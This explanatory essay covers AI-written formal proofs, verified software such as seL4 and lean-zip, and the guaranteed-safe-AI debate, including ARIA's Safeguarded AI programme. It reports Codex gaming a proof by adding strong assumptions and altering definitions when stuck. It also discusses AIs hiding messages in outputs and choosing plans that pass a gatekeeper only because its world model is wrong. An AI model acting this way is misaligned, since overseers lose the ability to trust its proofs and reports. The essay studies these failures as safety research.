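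They argue that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubted is valuable only if people use it to do more mathematics. By that standard, they think the Fermat code "probably has little ongoing value". They also claim that a "lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all", because it wastes money and discourages people from doing the job well.

Buzzard sounded more positive a month earlier. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* quotes his statement that the project showed AI-written formalisations "are now robust enough to be built upon". The two views are compatible. The code was good enough for Claude to build later parts of the proof on earlier parts it had written, but mathematicians want definitions that they would choose themselves and that work with everything else in mathlib.

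The Stacks library has a better chance than the Fermat code, because it follows a text that people wrote as a reference and Axiom links each piece of Lean to its tag in the original. Avigad and colleagues published their warning before the library's release, so they weren't judging it. The test will be whether mathematicians outside Axiom use it in their own proofs, and a few weeks is too short to tell.

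For overseeing AI, correct definitions matter more than elegance, and some statements take far more reading to check than others. Xataka notes that mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis fits on one line. But a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting results that mathlib doesn't have.

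### Who checks the definitions?

It seems nobody has carefully checked all the definitions in Axiom's previous release. On 27 October 2026 the company announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which says that every basic building block of finite symmetry appears on a certain list. The human proof takes up tens of thousands of pages. The Lean statement draws on over 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

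This is better evidence than it sounds, because if an AI had defined one of the groups on the list incorrectly, the real group would normally be missing, making the theorem false and a valid proof impossible. But a proof only rules out mistakes that make the list too short. If a faulty definition let in extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

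While formalising a published proof of one part of the classification, Axiom's engineers also found counterexamples to a claim the proof relied on. Other proofs of the result were unaffected, and Axiom Math published a new one. Checking proofs with the kernel can therefore expose errors in work that experts had accepted, but people still have to check the definitions, and they mostly haven't done so yet.

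Mathematicians disagree about how much work that would be. In the *sloplib* discussion, Buzzard said that people would have to verify the important definitions but that this wouldn't take long. Chris Henson, who mostly reviews computer science, replied that he spends a lot of effort on any definition an AI helped to write. Shreyas Srinivas explained why such effort is necessary. He had asked OpenAI's Codex to formalise a well-known theorem about computer networks, and when it got stuck, it added unreasonably strong assumptions to the intermediate results. When he objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions.

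Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are now trying to organise AI-written mathematics by incubating Tau Ceti, an open library in which people write the plans, AIs write all the code, and other AIs review it against human-written rules. The reviewers must look for statements that are empty or don't mean what they should. The project's organisers call AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy" and expect trust to grow as more theorems build on them. They won't submit any of the code to mathlib, although mathlib's contributors may adapt it.

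Avigad and colleagues want more support for this kind of work. According to Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, they think most of mathematics could be in Lean within three years, and they call for a non-profit platform that mathematicians control. Tau Ceti's contributors currently pay for the AI that writes their code. Its organisers pay for the early reviews, but say "we don't really have a budget" for them. By contrast, Axiom raised $200 million in its last funding round.

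## Can verified software be built at a useful scale?

Long before AI could write proofs, research teams had verified a few useful programs by hand. The best known are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler. Both have held up well against attempts to break them, but each took experts years of work, and both are tiny by commercial standards. Since 2025, AI has greatly reduced the work needed to produce proofs, although most of the evidence comes from small programs.

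### What people proved by hand

A microkernel is the small part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine everything else on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe in *seL4* how they verified one with 8,700 lines of C. They wrote a specification of how the kernel should respond to every request from a program, then proved in Isabelle that the C code never departs from it. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and that no program can subvert it with a malformed request.

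Most of the work went into invariants, which are conditions that must hold before and after every operation. For example, every reference the kernel might use must point to a real object of the right type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and had to show that nothing in the kernel breaks them.

The seL4 proof covered 7,500 lines of C, according to *Proof Statistics* by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and the parts written in assembly language were correct. Later proofs extended the result to the machine code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. They also showed that one program can't read or change another's data without permission, although they don't cover secrets that leak through timing.

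Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went on seL4 itself and 9 on reusable tools and libraries. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, uses the 20 person-years to get half a person-day of proof work per line of code. The 11 person-years spent on seL4 itself work out to about a quarter of a person-day per line, but that is still five times the effort of designing and writing the kernel.

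The seL4 team thought this was good value for software that needs a high level of assurance. In their 2009 paper, they cite an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for a demanding security certification, which would come to $87 million for seL4. On their website, they give the same rule as $1,000 a line, so the comparison is weak evidence. The bugs found during verification are a better argument. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

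CompCert is a compiler for a large part of the C language. Xavier Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a proof in Rocq that the machine instructions CompCert generates behave as the original program prescribes. The project took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, 14% of which define the compiler itself. One difficult step is deciding which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. To save work, Leroy let unverified code make that choice and used a small verified checker to reject it if it is wrong.

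Independent testing supports CompCert's proof. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that John Regehr's team found 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. The few bugs in CompCert were in a part that Leroy hadn't verified and in CompCert's model of the hardware. The team spent about six years of processor time looking for cases where CompCert generated wrong code, and found none once those bugs were fixed.

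### Attacking a verified helicopter

Fisher and her co-authors describe High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme that tested whether verified software could protect whole vehicles. DARPA hired professional attackers, known as a red team, and gave them the source code and six weeks with each vehicle.

At first the red team easily took over a small quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer. They could also have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots, or sent it wherever they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

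Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in languages designed to rule out memory errors, and proved that it would ignore any message without the right credentials. The red team spent another six weeks trying to break in and failed.

For the harder second round, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and ran two separate compartments on top of it. One held the verified code for communicating with the ground, and the other Linux and an unverified camera application. DARPA gave the red team full control of the Linux compartment, as if they had already broken in. The red team destroyed the camera application in mid-flight, but couldn't get out of the compartment or disrupt the flight. In February 2017 the Little Bird flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised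 some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its route safely.

This is strong evidence, because the attackers had the source code and a position inside the machine. But DARPA excluded hardware attacks and radio jamming, and the attackers in 2017 didn't have today's AI to help them search the unverified code.

Most of the software on these vehicles had no proof. The researchers verified a few critical components and the isolation between compartments, and accepted that the rest could fail. This protects against one program interfering with another, but not against a program doing its own job badly. A faulty navigation system can fly a helicopter into a hill without interfering with any other program.

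### Why bigger systems cost so much more

HACMS avoided verifying everything because proofs grow faster than the systems they cover. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large projects and found that a proof's length grows with the square of its statement's length. Their earlier work found that effort rises in proportion to proof length, so doubling the length of a specification should roughly quadruple the effort.

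Sorting a list shows why the specification matters more than the code. A weak specification might require only an output that has the right length and is in order. A program that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 would satisfy that for any list of three numbers. Adding a rule that every number in the output must come from the input still lets a program turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A full specification also requires each number to appear as many times in the output as in the input. The same correct sorting program satisfies all three specifications, but the proof gets longer each time.

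The example comes from microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post by Gernot Heiser, who helped to create seL4. He objects to researchers who rank projects by lines of proof per line of code, and gives the sizes of the specifications as well:

| System | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 |
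| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 |
| Ironclad | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 |

SeKVM's specification is about a third as long as seL4's and its proof is about a seventh as long, which roughly fits the rule. CertiKOS doesn't fit, and Heiser warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few systems. Ironclad's proof is short because its developers used an automatic solver, while the other three teams wrote their proofs by hand.

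If proof length grows with the square of specification length for whole systems, a system with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would need a proof a hundred times as long. At the rate of seL4's 2009 proof, that would take about 1,100 person-years.

Engineers can avoid some of this by dividing a system into parts and verifying each separately. Splitting it into ten equal parts would cut the effort to about a tenth, ignoring the work of proving that the parts fit together. This suits CompCert because a compiler works in a series of separate passes. Between Leroy's paper and 2018, CompCert grew to about 100,000 lines and six person-years of work, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, so the effort per line did not rise. In seL4, however, almost everything is connected to everything else, and Heiser doubts that anyone could divide it.

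Changes to verified software take a lot of work for the same reason, and most commercial software changes every week. The seL4 team once added a request that combined several existing ones, which took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke many of the invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

By 2016, Heiser's group estimated that verified code cost two to three times as much as ordinary software (microkerneldude, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, 2016). Few companies would pay even that. Kleppmann argues that this is because bugs usually cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and users bear much of the cost of bugs anyway.

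### How far AI has cut the cost

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would change this calculation, because people who use a language model to write proofs don't need PhD-level training.

The longest-running comparison uses DafnyBench, a set of verified programs in the programming language Dafny. Dafny's verifier hands most of each proof to an automatic solver, but the programmer has to supply hints. A typical hint is a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop. In DafnyBench the hints have been removed, and a model has to put enough of them back for the verifier to accept the program. The best model in the original study succeeded on about 68% of the programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated the test in 2025, the best model succeeded on about 89%.

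*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which reports the repeat, gives this progress as a rise from 68% to 96%. The 96% counts every task that at least one of the models solved, so 89% is the fairer comparison.

That work also introduced a harder test called "vericoding", in which an AI is given a formal specification and must write both the program and the proof. The full collection has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Success rates ranged from 82% in Dafny to 27% in Lean. Dafny's solver probably explains part of the gap, since it fills in steps that a model working in Lean has to find for itself. The mix of tasks also differed between languages.

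These scores date from September 2025, and models have become far better at Lean since then. Claude wrote its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At that speed, it would write as many lines as the 2009 seL4 proof contains in about four hours. This isn't a forecast for seL4, because AI-written proofs are padded and proving theorems in number theory is different from verifying an operating system. But writing out a long proof, which accounted for most of the cost in 2009, is no longer the main obstacle.

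However, if the length of a proof grows with the square of the specification's length, a hundredfold fall in the cost per line allows a specification only ten times as long for the same money. The benchmarks are also weak evidence about large systems, because a typical vericoding task takes fewer than 100 lines of code. The seL4 team's hardest problem was keeping invariants true across thousands of lines, a problem that hardly arises in such short programs.

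Heiser wrote in April 2025 that there was "a snowball's chance in hell" of automatic tools verifying something as complex as seL4 any time soon. He was referring to solvers, which can handle only some specifications. Language models can write the kind of proof that the seL4 team wrote by hand, so his reasons don't apply to them directly. An AI-written proof of a new kernel like seL4 would be a good test of whether he was too pessimistic.

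### What happened to lean-zip

The best-examined piece of AI-written verified software is lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib. Ten AI agents wrote it, along with the proof that decompression reverses compression. In April 2026 the proof covered any input smaller than a gigabyte. By June, when Lean's developers presented it, the person calling the program could set the limit.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer spent a weekend in April attacking the earlier version with Claude. The programmer first deleted all the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up on learning that the code was verified. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, which are programs that bombard software with altered inputs until something breaks, and wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on past attacks on zlib. After about 19 hours and 105 million runs, it had found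 two bugs.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of the compressed data inside, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking it against the actual file size. A 156-byte file with a false size of several exabytes (millions of terabytes) in its header could make the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use this to disable a service that accepts uploads. The standard `unzip` program makes the missing check. Nobody had proved any theorems about this part of lean-zip.

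The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store an array of bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size for its own records. It holds the total in 64 bits, so if the requested size is the largest possible number, the total wraps round to 23, like a car's odometer passing 99,999. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read a much larger file into them, which overwrote adjacent memory. Attackers often use such errors, called heap buffer overflows, to take control of a computer. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that month, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post came out.

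Neither bug contradicts the theorem, and several readers complained about the headline for this reason in the Hacker News discussion *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026). Another reader, who praised the work, made the more useful point that the theorem only covers data that lean-zip itself compressed. It doesn't establish what happens when users decompress files from strangers, which are the files that matter most for security.

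The proof did rule out corrupted data. Within the size limit, and as long as the compiler and runtime work properly, no file can change when it is compressed and then decompressed. Claude also found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is remarkable for compression software, since zlib has had such errors for decades. But the proofs don't fully explain this. Claude credited Lean's type system, and the archive code, which has no proofs, had no memory errors either, so much of the benefit may have come from writing the program in Lean.

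### What the companies promise

Cade Metz of *The New York Times* reports that several companies hope to verify the world's software with Lean, including Axiom, Logical Intelligence, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Palo Alto startup &Truth. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded &Truth, argues that the methods behind the recent results in mathematics will also work on programs. Experts take years to verify an application by hand, and these companies are building AI systems that they hope will do it in hours or days.

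Metz gives no test results for any of them. Axiom has shown that it can formalise mathematics on a huge scale, but that isn't evidence that it can verify a web browser. HACMS set a good standard for such evidence. A company could publish its specification and code, and let outsiders with AI tools spend six weeks attacking the finished program.

Progress in verified software may be slower than in mathematics. Models learn to write proofs by trial and error, using a proof checker to test their attempts, so they need a large supply of statements to prove. Mathematicians have been writing precise statements for centuries, and mathlib already has many of them in Lean, but hardly any commercial program has a formal specification. Someone has to write one before training can start, and Metz notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

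An AI could write the specifications too, but weak ones would reward it for incorrect programs. With the weakest version of the sorting task, a model that always returned 0, 1, 2 would get full marks. Shreyas Srinivas had a similar problem in mathematics when Codex kept adding assumptions to make a theorem easier to prove.

Unlike the Riemann Hypothesis, a software specification also tends to change while people are working on the proof. When a proof about seL4 failed, the fault could be in the proof, the code or the specification. The first stage of the project led to about 300 changes in the main specification. Around half of the changes at that stage fixed mistakes in the design, and the rest made the proof more convenient. A model in training would have to learn to fix design mistakes without using changes of convenience to make its task trivial, and the proof checker can't distinguish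 the two kinds of change.

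## Can proofs say anything about the physical world?

The theorems about seL4 and lean-zip describe what a program does with its inputs. A proof that an AI's actions are safe also needs a world model. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI think people can make world models good enough to limit the risk from powerful AI. Critics think this works only for simple, well-understood systems, and that the worst dangers lie outside those systems.

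### The framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from a world model, a safety specification that sets out which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the world model describes.

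In the formal version, the world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the possible next states with their probabilities. If nobody knows the right probabilities, it can return a set of candidate probabilities. The specification gives each combination of AI and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within an agreed range. The world model must cover every effect that matters to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where possible.

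Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
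| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything that humans might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | 10: a sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Fuzzing, which Claude used to attack lean-zip, is at level 4 or 5 on the verifier's scale. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it hasn't covered. A proof that the chance of failure is below a certain number is at level 9. Developers can mix levels within one system, for example by using a rigorous model of a car's sensors and a looser one of pedestrians.

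The paper's examples vary widely in difficulty. An AI that translates programs from C to Rust needs a world model that covers only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. An AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems would need a model of how the whole climate responds to each intervention.

### The gatekeeper

Nobody can currently prove much about the inside of a large neural network, so the framework's supporters propose to check its outputs. In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's core authors, describes a gatekeeper that checks the proof the AI supplies with each solution before letting the solution affect the world. ARIA built its Safeguarded AI programme around this plan and later narrowed the programme.

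The gatekeeper isn't enough on its own when the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system while it runs and disabling the AI if events don't match the model's predictions. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the car also needs a simpler backup that can bring it to a safe stop.

The backup also makes the proofs easier. Ammann, who co-wrote the framework paper, describes a design in which the gatekeeper only has to prove that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still take over and recover. It doesn't have to prove that the advanced AI will stay safe indefinitely. If the gatekeeper can't prove that the backup could still recover, the backup takes over while recovery is still possible.

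A solution could also meet the specification and still carry a hidden message, for instance to manipulate the people who read it. Ammann proposes making the AI prove that its answer is the only correct one. An AI asked for the prime factors of 8051, smaller one first, can answer 83 and 97 or decline to answer, so it can convey at most one bit of information. But most useful requests have many good answers. If a million bridge designs would meet a specification, the AI's choice among them could carry about 20 bits. Ammann suggests limiting how much information the answer can carry where uniqueness is impractical. A sceptical commenter asked what share of economically valuable work has unique, provable answers, and got no estimate.

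### A certificate for a robot near a ledge

A proof about an uncertain future doesn't have to examine every possible future. Suppose a robot is working two metres from a ledge on a windy roof. According to the world model, it moves one metre every second, either away from the ledge with probability 10/11 or towards it with probability 1/11. The engineers want to know the chance that it ever reaches the ledge.

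They can answer with a function V that gives each position a danger score, which is 1 at the edge and falls by a factor of ten with each metre away from it. The score is 0.1 at one metre, 0.01 at two and 0.001 at three. From two metres, the robot's next score will be 0.001 with probability 10/11 or 0.1 with probability 1/11, which averages 0.01. The same calculation works at any other distance, so the score never rises on average.

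If a huge number of robots all start at two metres, and each stops if it reaches the edge, their average score starts at 0.01 and can't rise, however long they run. Every robot at the edge scores 1 and no robot scores below 0, so if more than 1% of them had reached the edge, the average would be above 0.01. That is impossible, so the chance of ever reaching the edge is at most 1%.

The same argument works for any system. If V is never negative, doesn't rise on average as the system runs, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and starts at 0.01, then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. V is a certificate, like the two factors of 8051. A verifier only has to check the conditions on V, each of which concerns a single state or step.

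### The cost of an imperfect model

The certificate limits the robot's risk in the model. If the real wind is stronger, so that the robot moves away from the ledge with probability only 2/3, its chance of eventually reaching the edge is 25%.

Mathematicians can quantify how much an inaccurate world model weakens a safety guarantee. The model gives each possible set of trajectories a probability, where a trajectory is one complete history of the system. The total variation distance between the model and reality, usually written δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of trajectories. The trajectories that reach an unsafe state are one such set, so the true probability of reaching an unsafe state can be at most δ higher than the model's. If a proof shows that this probability is at most 1% in the model, the true probability is at most 1% + δ. A δ of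 0.1% raises the limit only to 1.1%, but a δ of 30% raises it to 31%, which leaves the proof guaranteeing very little.

Small errors add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that is certain to be safe in the model will stay safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step a second, the guaranteed minimum probability of staying safe is about 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day and 35% for twelve days. The real system may do much better, since many errors are harmless, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. For the robot, a lasting error about the wind eventually pushes δ close to 100%, because the modelled robot and the real one on the roof would move towards the ledge at visibly different rates.

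Most of the argument about guaranteed safe AI is about δ. A kernel can check V because V and the world model are both mathematical objects, but it can't check δ, which compares the model with the physical world. People have to estimate δ from measurements and their understanding of the system, and measuring rare errors is slow. Even if every step were independent, engineers would need to observe about three million steps without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million.

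That confidence would also last only as long as conditions stayed the same. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection to ordinary testing. A self-driving car might complete a million safe miles, and then human drivers might get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The objection is fair, but it applies just as much to a world model built from data on the same million miles.

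The AI's own choices also affect δ. An AI that searches hard for plans that pass the gatekeeper may find some that pass only because the model is wrong. If the model underestimates the wind in one corner of the roof, a route through that corner will look safer than it is, and an AI looking for the quickest acceptable route may well choose it. So a model that was accurate for the plans engineers tested could be badly wrong for the plans a powerful AI chooses.

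### Certificates that computers learn

The robot's danger score is a simple formula, but nobody can guess the right formula for a complicated machine. Researchers therefore train a neural network as V. A verifier searches for a state where the network breaks one of the conditions, and the researchers use that state to train the network further. They repeat this until the verifier proves that no such state exists.

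This method works, but mostly on small systems. A typical published example is balancing a pendulum upright, which has two state variables, its angle and its speed, and other examples have a few more. Many verifiers divide the possible states into small cells and check each one, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables make 10,000 cells and six make a trillion. A model of a national power grid or a virus infecting a person would need far more than six variables.

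The AI that controls the system creates a similar problem if engineers try to verify it directly. A common method tracks the range of values that each calculation could produce, but these ranges can grow much too wide. Omohundro gives an example in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024). If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a method that treats the two values as independent will give a range from −1 to 1. A large network contains billions of calculations, and another commenter said that the ranges become enormous even for tiny models on toy tasks, so the results for a modern language model would be useless.

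Omohundro accepts that verifying such networks directly may not be fruitful. He wants the AI to write a program or a simple controller instead, along with a proof that it's safe. There would then be much less to verify, and AI is now far better at writing proofs than it was when he suggested this. The other commenter thought that requiring this for every potentially dangerous use of AI would be "cripplingly uncompetitive". A small controller may be enough for a pendulum, but nobody has shown that one can match a large network at driving through a city.

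### The critics' case

The most detailed criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He starts from the fact that proofs apply to symbols. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but they proved that bugs in the code would not make it fail, not that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would leave most of it. Nobody has proved that self-driving cars won't crash either, despite the money and lives at stake.

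Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are even harder to model. To predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, he says, researchers would have to simulate years of the virus's activity in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone, researchers would have to model everyone who might eventually read it and agree on what counts as misleading.

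A perfect model would still need data about the present state of the world. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of one human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson doubts that AI will provide the missing models and data in time. He expects it to help with proofs, but modelling has already taken experts millions of hours, and an AI that only matched them might not change much. A superintelligent AI might, but the danger would already have arrived by then.

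Dickson's last objection is that a proof may not apply to a particular machine. A buyer might receive a valid proof that a DNA synthesiser can't make dangerous sequences, but the machine itself could have a defect or a secret backdoor. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer running it. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would need continuous, intrusive inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

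Zac Hatfield-Dodds reaches a similar conclusion in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification, and he maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool with about a million users. He declined an offer to co-author the framework paper. He argues that even a small language model is far too big to verify, and that a world model doesn't solve the problem of safety because "you've just moved it around a bit". Developers would still have to convince him that the model matches reality, and he would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

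He also objects to the idea that people could avoid building generally capable AI by using AI only as a tool for writing verified software. Ordinary software won't match machine learning at everything, so companies would keep using machine learning where it works better. Someone could also turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

### What the replies answer

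Ammann answers the objection about precision by making the world model deliberately vague. A useful model doesn't have to predict a machine's exact temperature if it can correctly guarantee that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. Engineers call this a sound over-approximation, because the model allows for everything that could happen and probably for much that couldn't.

Suppose the engineers assume only that the robot moves away from the ledge with probability at least 2/3. They can then use a new danger score that halves with every metre from the ledge. This score never rises on average for any wind in that range, even if the wind keeps changing, so they no longer have to add δ. But from two metres, the new certificate only guarantees a risk below 25%. To get below 1%, the robot has to start seven metres from the ledge, but its work may be at two metres.

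This answers Dickson's demand for complete data well, because a vague model doesn't need exact starting conditions, but it only partly answers his main point. Someone still has to show that the real wind is within the assumed range, and if the range is too wide, it could be impossible to approve any useful action. Engineers often know safe ranges for temperatures and steel beams, but human psychology is harder to bound. When a commenter asked Ammann how to write a sound over-approximation of it, the only proposal in the thread was to limit how many bits of information an AI may send to people, and nobody knows what limit would be safe.

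One of Ammann's own examples shows how far practice is behind the theory. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the rubber on its bat with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that it came with no certified limit on its error. A safety proof would need a limit on how wrong the simulation could be.

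For viruses, Ammann proposes a narrower test than simulating a body. Researchers would pair each protein that a virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus could not infect anyone. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a safety check. So Dickson was wrong that only a full simulation would work, although Ammann agrees that her larger plan to use such checks to defend against diseases is beyond current capabilities.

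Omohundro says that the proposal he wrote with the physicist Max Tegmark in 2023 never required a computer to decide which DNA is safe. A panel of biologists would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that a machine can't make anything else. This defeats Hatfield-Dodds's objection that the proposal needs a thousand years of progress in microbiology. But Dickson also criticises the 2024 framework paper, which Omohundro co-wrote, and the list doesn't defend that paper's example of an AI that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence is below a set limit.

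Dickson's claim that supporters mostly promise a failure rate of zero is weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow a proof that the chance of failure is below some number greater than zero. They also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets critics examine them. That is a real advantage, but another of their arguments is less convincing. They say that if an AI can predict the world well enough to carry out a complicated, dangerous plan, people should be able to make a sufficiently accurate world model. An attacker only has to predict one plan that works, whereas the world model has to be right about every plan the gatekeeper might approve.

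To address portability, Ammann proposes using cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a particular machine. This could stop a seller from swapping out the approved software. Someone would still need to inspect how the hardware was made, and she agrees that people would have to trust it.

On whether AI will help in time, she expects it to suggest parts of a world model and find mistakes, while people check the result. Since then, AI has become extremely good at proofs, as both sides expected. We can learn little about modelling from the Riemann proof, because mathematicians don't have to compare the zeta function with anything outside mathematics.

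She thinks the approach suits subjects that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains. Her most important concession is that she doesn't recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular people decide to do. She hopes that many narrow uses would still add up to a lot of protection, especially for critical infrastructure.

Hatfield-Dodds replied under her post that supporters talk about closed, well-understood systems when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about powerful AI in general when they argue that it's important. This objection seems right, and none of the replies fully answers it. Protecting power grids would be valuable even if it didn't reduce most other AI risks, but that is a weaker claim than saying the approach can make powerful AI safe.

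He also said that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and it makes sense to watch for signs that the model is wrong. But monitoring works best when errors appear gradually. A sudden gust could carry the robot over the ledge before the backup had time to act.

### A bet about a lock

Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the framework paper was less than a year old, and ARIA and others were already funding projects that would test the agenda.

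As a possible demonstration, Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed designing a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds had already bet a co-author of the framework paper that this wouldn't happen, staking $10,000 against $1,000. For him to lose, someone must verify a design and make at least three copies of the lock by the end of 2026, and experts who have seen the design must then try to pick it and fail by the end of 2027.

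A lock is a good test because it's a simple physical object, with a few rigid parts that can be made from materials with known properties. Its designers would still have to define every way of picking it, including with tools that nobody has invented yet. The co-author later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. That is better evidence that the agenda had attracted little physical work than that such a lock is impossible.

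## What has ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme bet on, and why did it change course?

ARIA set out to test guaranteed safe AI through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that started in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. It planned to build a working gatekeeper and show that it could safely run something like a power grid. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained the AI, and it later dropped the planned trials on physical systems too. The money now goes into tools for writing and checking proofs, and into software that can withstand attacks.

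### The original bet

David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, designed the programme and was its first director. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, divided the work into three technical areas and gave each the job of disproving a common objection:

| Area | Objection | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and safety requirements for grids, epidemics and so on |
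| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets such a specification would not be economically competitive | A simulated controller with a proven limit on risk that outperforms uncertified ones |
| Applications | Nobody would use such an AI, because the economy would adopt ordinary AI instead | An organisation that uses one in its real operations |

The machine-learning area had to supply AI models to help experts write the world model and others to search for proofs. It also had to supply the controller, a neural network trained so that a verifier could prove properties of it.

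Dalrymple also had a political aim. In his simple game-theory model, rival powers decide whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the most dangerous period is over. In the model, they could all agree to this if the restriction lasted less than 15 years and the restricted AI delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. A gatekeeper that balanced a power grid would be evidence that the second condition was realistic.

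Rivals who made such an agreement would need to check each other's proofs, so Dalrymple wanted the scaffolding to be open source. He wanted to keep the machine-learning work secret because he expected it to make AI easier to misuse. In April 2025 ARIA (2025) was offering a total of £1 million to help up to five teams prepare bids. The main call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), followed in June and offered £18 million to a single British non-profit. It barred companies and universities from hosting the work because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

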